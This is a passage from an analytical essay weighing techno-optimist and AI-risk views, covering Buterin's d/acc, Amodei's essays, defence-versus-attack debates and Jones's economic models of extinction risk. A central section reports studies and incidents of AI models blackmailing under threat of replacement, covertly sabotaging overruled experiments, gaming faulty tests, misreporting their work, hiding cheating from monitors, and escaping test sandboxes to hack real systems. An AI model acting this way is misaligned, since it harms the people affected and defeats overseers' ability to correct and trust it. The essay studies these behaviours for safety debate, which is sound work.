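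An accelerationist could fairly object that any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign, which is a lot of central power for a programme based on distrust of it. The all-or-nothing design prevents favouritism, but it wouldn't stop one body from withholding its signature to extract concessions from the others. Buterin calls both policies stopgaps because he expects whatever runs on a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later.

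### Amodei's hopes and fears

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written two long essays about the future of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what AI might achieve, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes what might go wrong. Both essays concern the same imagined system, which is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

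In the first essay, Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that occur about once a year. A few talented people make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that talent is scarce, and guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That progress might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150 years.

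Cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run, which limits how much AI can speed up research. If half of a project is thinking and half is waiting for results, instant thinking only doubles its speed. Amodei accepts that some delays are unavoidable, which is why he doesn't predict a century of progress in one year. His prediction relies on AI running many projects at once and choosing better experiments. He presents this as a guess, and it is a reasonable one.

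The second essay covers five dangers: AI systems with aims of their own, terrorists, dictators, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects. On terrorism, Amodei argues that the intelligence that cures diseases could also be used to spread them. Someone able to make a plague today probably has years of training and a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who would like to make one doesn't know how. A highly capable AI would give the loner that skill. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

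He takes a middle position on misalignment. He doesn't believe anyone can show from first principles that AI will seek power, since training seems to give models a range of humanlike characters rather than one fixed goal. But he thinks training is unpredictable enough that some system might turn out to be both destructive and persistent.

Amodei's two essays are consistent, since in the first he had already called the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the second more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies include laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices and findings, and research on reading a model's internal workings.

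Amodei doesn't propose a halt, although some critics accuse Anthropic of racing to build what he warns about. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. He would instead deny China advanced chips and let democracies use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

He overstates the case against slowing down. If chips are the greatest bottleneck, as he says, a treaty that limited everyone's chips could slow everyone, but no such treaty exists. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Nielsen points out that people have often restricted profitable technologies, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But a treaty on AI would be much harder to get and to enforce because AI, unlike those technologies, is expected to help win wars.

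### Safety as a product of progress

Jason Crawford writes about the history of technology and studies what makes societies advance. In his draft essay *Towards a philosophy of safety*, he observes that industry has made people much safer from famine, fire and disease, while adding hazards such as car crashes and radiation. He accepts that AI may add an existential hazard. He sees safety as one of the goals of progress. Passengers want to arrive alive, so a safer car is a better car, even if nobody builds a fast car for the sake of its seat belts.

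In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Crawford also argues that the public ignored AI risk for so long because people didn't think AI would work, even though they were already quite ready to believe that technology is dangerous.

In an answer about sudden leaps in AI ability, included in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, Crawford calls AI safety "a real issue" but regards it as mostly a job for the people who build the technology. He thinks such leaps are too speculative to predict. That may be so, but a scenario can be hard to predict without being unlikely. Crawford has also discussed insurance and bug bounties for AI on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Insurance gives companies a reason to prevent losses that an insurer could pay for, but extinction isn't one of them, and Buterin's liability rules have the same gap.

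Crawford would accept a ban on research if it were narrow, such as a ban on making pathogens more dangerous, or if it were temporary and lasted only until scientists had worked out safety procedures. One reader thought this was too weak a response to a threat of extinction. They may disagree less than it seems, because a ban that lasted until somebody had solved alignment could last a long time.

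### Whether defence can keep up with attack

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years. In its worse ending, a misaligned system wins the American government's trust, builds factories across the prairies, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives its AI great powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest could fit our buildings with germ-killing lamps and air filters.

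He suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warning and quarantine by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so these defences would bring the number down to about one or less, and the outbreak would die out.

The calculation depends heavily on detection. Without the quarantine, the reduction is only sixfold, and each case of measles would still infect two or three people. Anyone designing a germ as a weapon would try to make it hard to detect, so Buterin proposes installing sensors that read genetic sequences from the environment, including ones nobody has seen before. He concedes that his argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which existing enzymes might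 not be able to break down).

Amodei is less hopeful about biology, because germs spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly. This is a good objection to relying on vaccines, but a weaker one to lamps and filters that are already running when the attack comes. The problem is getting people to install them in time. Yudkowsky makes this point in the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where he asks why, if defensive AI stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots.

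Buterin and Amodei both expect defenders to do better in computing. A company can search its software for flaws before releasing it, so if its bug-finder is as good as the attackers', the attackers should find little left to exploit. That helps less with old machines that nobody updates. To protect people against manipulation, Buterin wants everyone to have a personal AI that is loyal to them. It could be useful even if it were somewhat less clever than the manipulator, just as a competent lawyer can tell you not to sign a contract that a brilliant one drafted.

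Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski adds that the best systems would all be on the same side, and could quietly fail to produce the defence that would have stopped them. Tom Davidson thinks people might catch this. A company could ask its AI for fifty defence ideas, ask human experts separately, and become suspicious if the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo expects the AI to fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only the crucial ones, and he thinks few people would recognise this as sabotage. He accepts that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. Defence can therefore work against a misaligned AI that people suspect or that has a trustworthy rival, but it offers little protection from one that everyone already trusts.

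Buterin says his case gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. When he wrote, the length of tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for its mostly software tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Fitting out the world's buildings would still take years.

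### Whether to spread AI widely

Spreading AI among many people makes it harder for one system or one government to dominate, but it also gives more people the ability to do harm. If only one person in a hundred million had both the wish and the patience to release a plague, there would be about 80 such people worldwide. A company that runs its own model can filter out dangerous answers, and Amodei says these filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the filters.

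Buterin thinks it is riskier for one actor to get far ahead, because nobody could then resist if its AI turned out to be misaligned. He doesn't conclude from this that speeding up the most capable models is good as long as they are open. Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models is dangerous and that one dominant AI shouldn't be the only plan, but would prefer international control.

But having many AI systems is safer only if they don't all fail together. Amodei doubts that they would check one another as people do, because companies train them in similar ways, which could go wrong in similar ways. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

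In 2023 Buterin doubted that a balance of power among AIs would be stable. Ethereum had needed deliberate effort to reduce the share of its network that depended on one program from above 70 per cent to under 45, and he feared that an AI able to improve itself would soon leave the others behind. His reply to *AI 2027* nevertheless depends on the second-strongest AI keeping up with the strongest. The two views are compatible if governments and developers work to keep the gap small, but d/acc would then require a balance that he thought unstable.

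### Whether anyone can speed up only the good part

An air filter is almost useless as a weapon, but many other defensive inventions are easier to misuse. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can help attackers as well as defenders. General-purpose AI is the hardest case because it speeds up nearly everything, including research on more powerful AI. Buterin acknowledges that even alignment research can have this effect. Developers can therefore choose to work on defensive technologies such as air filters, but they can't build a general-purpose AI that helps only defenders.

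Accelerationists may add that nobody can reliably sort inventions in advance. Buterin acknowledges that the categories have unclear boundaries, but says that "freedom" does too and is still a useful idea. His answer works well for deciding what to fund but less well for deciding what to prohibit, because a mistaken ban might deny patients a cure, while a mistaken grant wastes money.

Nielsen also notes that markets often undersupply safety, and that Buterin's first essay doesn't specify how they should change. For example, a landlord who buys ultraviolet lamps also protects people his tenants would have infected on the train, but those people pay him nothing. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises a related worry that the programme depends on builders continuing to make only what meets its criteria, and on others continuing to praise them for it, perhaps for generations. Incentives may erode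 that culture. Buterin's later proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment would partly address this by rewarding caution even in people who have never heard of d/acc. Balvi, a fund that began with a cryptocurrency windfall, already pays for research on far-ultraviolet light and air quality, but applying the results in most of the world's public buildings would probably require government money or new building codes.

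## What the behaviour of recent AI systems shows

Techno-optimists and people concerned about AI risk disagree about whether training reliably produces systems that do what people want. Barnett and colleagues, and Belrose and Pope, think it mostly does. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour will not last once systems are powerful. The two theories imply different behaviour, so experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial test.

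| | Optimistic theory | Concerned theory |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | They follow the patterns in the training data | They fit the training situations but may go astray in new ones |
| Faults | Rare, and much like human faults | Often strange, and more serious in more capable systems |
| Correction | Each version has fewer faults than the last | Correcting a fault may only hide it |
| Concealment | Systems almost never hide their aims unless someone steers them into it | Systems will hide their aims once they are capable enough to gain by it |

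Both theories allow for some cheating, so a list of misdeeds can't show which is right. More useful evidence comes from how misconduct spreads and what happens when developers try to remove it.

### How far bad training spreads

In 2025 researchers trained language models to write computer code with security holes. The models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They said humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which summarises the research, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen, a Chinese model.

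Those researchers had chosen the bad examples on purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a developer could cause the same thing by accident. They gave coding tasks from the company's real training to a model that had learned about ways to cheat on them, and rewarded it for passing. The model cheated, and also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage work and fake agreement with its developers' aims. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for Yudkowsky's institute, Rogero (2026) adds that further training on people's ratings removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. People concerned about AI risk had predicted this kind of partial repair.

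However, MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. The last remedy is counterintuitive, but one explanation is that a model learns to be a rule-breaker when it is rewarded for breaking a rule, and not when it is rewarded for something it was allowed to do. Rogero says that nobody understands well why this remedy works, and that other researchers have found gaps in it.

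The effect also varies between set-ups. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Sid Black and colleagues repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public and found some misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found cheating without the broader misalignment.

Belrose and Pope had predicted that a system's apparent goals would follow the patterns in its training data. Emergent misalignment fits that prediction if the pattern is the character of someone who would write sabotaged code. But the training data also contained other patterns, including plain bad programming. To use the prediction, a developer would have to know in advance which pattern the model would pick up.

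### Staged conflicts and their repair

Anthropic's best-known tests, from 2025, put AI agents in invented situations where their goals conflicted with people's. In one, an agent faced replacement and could expose an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a harsher version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", several models cancelled an emergency alert and let an executive die.

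Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A zero on a famous test proves little by itself, since a model can learn the test. Anthropic's researchers therefore compared several ways of removing the fault:

- Training on good behaviour in situations much like the test cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent.
- Adding the model's ethical reasons to the same examples cut it to 3 per cent.
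- Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma, and the model only gave advice, did as well with a twenty-eighth of the data.

The conversations were quite unlike the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The narrower method of training on situations resembling the test can fail. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

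These results are some of the best evidence for the optimists. Anthropic now thinks the fault came mostly from the model's initial training on text, and that its later safety training, almost entirely chat, did too little to discourage it. Anthropic has since found a fix that also works in situations unlike those in the training. But it doesn't claim to have solved alignment, and it says its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

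Other models still fail staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in a fictional laboratory whose staff had overruled its objections to an experiment. They ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes overrode the staff openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

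The results for the ten models are encouraging, but a model that sabotaged its users 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 12 per cent chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and mostly used a few models in that search. A low score may only mean that they didn't find the scenarios in which that model would fail.

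### Cheating among AI agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, but most safety tests examine one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code merely to get past it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

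Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

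The cheating then spread. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

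Vaid thinks that agents treat acceptance as permission. They copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But the record also showed them a way to pass the faulty test, which honest code always failed. A teammate's cheat was the first thing they had seen work, which probably explains why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

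Some of the results favour the optimists. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Honest agents could also discourage others from cheating by warning them. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, but only 2 did when there were two warnings. Seeing an accepted cheat made an agent more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent against 32), but a fresh agent working from its notes was hardly affected (39 per cent against 32).

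Most of the detailed experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat himself. The cheating rates he found may therefore be a poor guide to other work. Still, the same model with the same weights went from cheating rarely to cheating nearly always because of what it saw its teammates do. A good score for one agent therefore doesn't show how a group will behave. This matters especially to the optimists who expect many AI systems to keep one another honest.

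### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, and they broke in to get the test answers. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on this narrow goal.

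Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months before anyone noticed, and that training continued after the company found out. Training would have reinforced the exploits if they helped the models score well. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the episode "a major warning shot" in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

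Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. In August it found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four and no others as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises supplied by the same outside partner. The instructions described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake.

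Anthropic at first blamed the set-up, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed everything was simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. Its researchers reran parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer each time that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that it might be doing harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

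The other incidents were less troubling. One model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real, although it kept going in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised.

Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise, coordinating with one another or trying to escape oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but they too were trying to do well on a test. So neither company has disclosed a system with a secret long-term plan, and Belrose and Pope would not expect such a system.

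The incidents are harder to reconcile with Thorstad's doubt that agents will seek power merely because it is useful. The agents sought access that nobody had given them, because it would help with a trivial goal. The exercises had asked them to hack something, so the incidents are weak evidence about an agent asked to book a flight, but they do show that an agent can put great effort into a trivial goal.

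Anthropic did not foresee the problem either. When it released Mythos 5, it reported that its automated tests had found a low level of misconduct, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The company has since simulated the incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement within months, but the rate is still high.

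### Ordinary use and successive generations

Experiments that look for failures exaggerate how common they are. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of sessions, and seriously evaded a check on its work in about 2 per cent, for example by claiming an approval it didn't have. Optimists can fairly say that such failures are rare and mostly do little damage. But if people ran a million such sessions a day, each kind of failure would occur about 20,000 times a day, and more often as use grew. It would help to compare these rates with those of human programmers, who sometimes overstate their success too.

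Recent models are also more honest in some respects. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, draws on Anthropic's own tests, in which an agent summarised its own coding work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6 per cent of the time.

Models have probably also become better at obeying instructions not to cheat. In 2025 METR tested a model that cheated on 80 per cent of attempts at a task. It still cheated on 80 per cent when the prompt said "Please do not cheat", and on 95 per cent when the prompt asked it to use only the methods the task's designer intended. Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's study looks like progress, although the tasks were different.

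The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat less. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third study found that more capable models cheated less. Differences in how developers train their models may matter more than ability.

Most experts consider current systems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Anthropic was assessing its own product, which is a reason for caution, but it had recently made its judgement less favourable. Anthropic (2026) had called the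 risk from Mythos 5 "very low" in June, and by 1 September it had changed this to "low" for its newer models because the incidents had made it less certain.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, said that existing models presented a low risk, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*. In the same month, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

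The two judgements are consistent, because a system can be low-risk either because it has good aims or because it couldn't do much harm with bad ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both reasons, arguing that the company's models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. The argument from limited abilities will weaken as models improve. Only the claim about misalignment supports the optimists' theory, and it depends largely on tests.

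### How far tests can be trusted

Staged tests may overstate the danger. Researchers invent a dilemma, rule out the easy solutions, and keep revising the scenario until the model misbehaves. A model trained on human stories may also produce the ending such a plot usually has. But some of the behaviour has appeared outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer who maintained a piece of software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

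Tests may also understate the danger, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Researchers looked inside the model during audits for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't say how the model's choices changed, so nobody can tell how much to discount its good results.

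One small experiment suggests that good behaviour in tests could need a large discount. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

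On a broader set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. It did so well that peralice at first took the remaining cases for grading errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the fictional laboratory, and secretly interfered in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. In its incident, Mythos 5 mistook a real system for a simulation and attacked it. A model may behave better if it thinks it is being watched but worse if it thinks nothing is real, so researchers can't correct for test-awareness by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate.

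Audits of real use deserve more weight than staged tests, but they aren't conclusive either, because ordinary work gives an agent few chances to do anything terrible. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only four serious incidents, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach a real target.

### Why both sides claim the same findings

To an optimist, the blackmail tests revealed a fault that Anthropic found, explained and removed within about a year. Barnett and colleagues expected this, and the excuses Mythos 5 made for continuing fit their view that AI's faults are human ones.

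Someone worried about AI can point out that an unplanned fault appeared in systems from five companies, and that after Anthropic removed it, a more capable model attacked real computers in a way its tests hadn't predicted. On this view, the danger lies in the faults developers haven't found, since each repair fixes only a known one.

Optimists and people worried about AI risk both describe recent systems accurately, but the optimists extrapolate from the falling rate of known faults and the worried from the growing harm done by unknown ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, calls it the company's best-aligned model so far and also the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. People trust a more capable model with more and watch it less, so its mistakes do more harm. If failures became ten times rarer but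 each did a hundred times the damage, the expected harm would still rise tenfold.

They also disagree about whether correcting a fault removes it or only hides it. In a 2025 experiment that both Vaid and Rogero cite, Bowen Baker and colleagues used a monitor that could detect plans to cheat by reading models' written reasoning. When they made the monitor part of the training reward, models under heavy training kept cheating but stopped writing down their plans to do so. So a correction can hide a fault without removing it, as the concerned had warned. But Anthropic's training on advice improved behaviour in situations the training had never covered, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned what to hide. The outcome seems to depend on the training method, and developers can learn which methods to avoid.

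On the present evidence, training produces systems that usually do what people want in situations like those their developers trained and tested them on, but are less dependable elsewhere. This is a better result than most people would expect from Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but a worse one than "You do get what you train for" suggests.

### Results that would favour each theory

Another case of a model cheating on a programming task would add little now, and so would another staged blackmail test, whatever its result. Fable 5.2 shows why such results are hard to interpret. It cheats less than any other model peralice tested, but its behaviour also changes the most when it is told about a test.

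The optimists' case would be much stronger if developers could predict their models' failures. Before releasing a model, a company could publish an estimate of how often it would seriously misbehave in kinds of work the tests didn't cover. Outsiders could later check the estimate against records of real use. If these estimates proved accurate for several generations, while the models grew more capable and the failure rates fell, it would be hard to argue that the models' good behaviour is only superficial. The case would be stronger still if models behaved equally well when they had good reason to think nobody was watching.

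The strongest evidence for those concerned about AI risk would be a system that pursued its own aim across many separate tasks and hid it, without having been trained or prompted to. One well-documented case would be very hard to square with Belrose and Pope's estimate of a 0.1 per cent chance that scheming arises spontaneously. It would also support their concern if the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour kept widening as models became more capable, because improving scores on safety tests would then be a reason for suspicion.

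Reliable methods of reading a network's motives would reassure even Soares. Anthropic tried the existing methods on Mythos 5 to find out whether it believed what it wrote about being in a simulation. The results only "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model was less sure than it claimed.

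## Whether delay costs more than it saves

Developers would learn more about their AI systems by testing them for longer, but in the meantime people would die whom a more advanced AI might have saved. Andreessen thinks these deaths are a decisive reason not to slow down. Whether he is right depends on how many deaths a delay would cause and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction.

### The break-even sum

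*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or a little over 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. If a superintelligence would end these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean that about 0.7 per cent of people died waiting for it, whereas extinction would kill everyone. For people alive now, a year's delay is therefore worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This threshold is lower when the risk is high, and half as large at a risk of 50 per cent, because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

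Belrose and Pope put the whole risk at about 1 per cent. If they are right, a delay that removed the risk completely would be worthwhile for no more than about 16 months. If the risk is 10 per cent, a little below Hubinger's estimate, such a delay would be worthwhile for up to 14 years. No real delay would remove all the risk, and a year of delay without safety work would lose just as many lives as a year with it and might not reduce the risk at all.

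The threshold also depends heavily on how many deaths AI can prevent. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the threshold would drop to about 0.07 points. Counting years of life instead of deaths would lower it further, to roughly 0.02 points, because most people who die in any given year are old. A treatment might give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take about forty from the average person.

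### Future generations

All of this leaves out people who haven't been born. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that advanced technology could support an immense population of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a vast number of lives worth living. He still concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed.

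If a civilisation that spread to the stars would last a billion years, starting a year late would lose a billionth of its history, while extinction now would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years. Deaths from ordinary causes during the delay hardly affect this calculation. The main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1 per cent a year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

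A techno-optimist can reply that we don't harm people by never creating them, and many philosophers agree. But there could be so many future people that someone who gives them even a little weight will reach much the same conclusion as Bostrom did in 2003. Successionists would add that those future lives needn't be human, though their argument works only if the AI systems are conscious and live well.

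### How much risk growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, society chooses the number of years *T* for which to run a powerful AI, so as to maximise

exp(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = *c*<sub>0</sub> exp(*gT*)

The first term is the chance that humanity survives if the AI brings an extinction risk of *d* a year. The second is how good life is at consumption *c*, which starts at *c*<sub>0</sub> and grows at rate *g* while the AI runs. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors then consume *c* forever.

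Another year of AI makes people richer by *g* and adds *d* to the risk. Society should stop when the two balance, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *d*

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, who value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 10. People should therefore run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

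That level of wealth depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life then rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the optimal policy in the model carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

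Economists use a number, γ, to measure how fast extra money loses its value. Logarithmic utility sets γ at 1, but economists often assume it is higher. If γ is 2 and we count today's consumption as 1, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/*c*. Life today scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7. In that case, society should run the AI for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57 per cent and carries a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, *g*/*d* falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

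Jones calls his values for *d* "completely made up", and he doesn't offer the model as a guide to when to stop. But the model does show that a techno-optimist who relies on growth alone must either assume the risk is very small or hold an unusual view of how much good more money does for people who are already rich.

Longer lives change the result. In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. Without AI, people live 100 years on average and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

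| Value of γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, doubling lifespans justifies several times as much risk as infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect how long people live, and a person who already has plenty still benefits from more years. So the best case for hurrying is medical, and Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths is stronger than his argument about growth.

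Jones also tries giving more weight to the distant future. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. But this calculation compares using AI now with never using it. If people could wait fifty years for a safer AI, later generations would still live longer, and only people living during those fifty years would lose by waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk is still falling. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option to delay, and in corrected code from August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

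Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. The two are equally bad from one person's point of view, but most people think the chance of extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the table allows.

### When to launch a superintelligence

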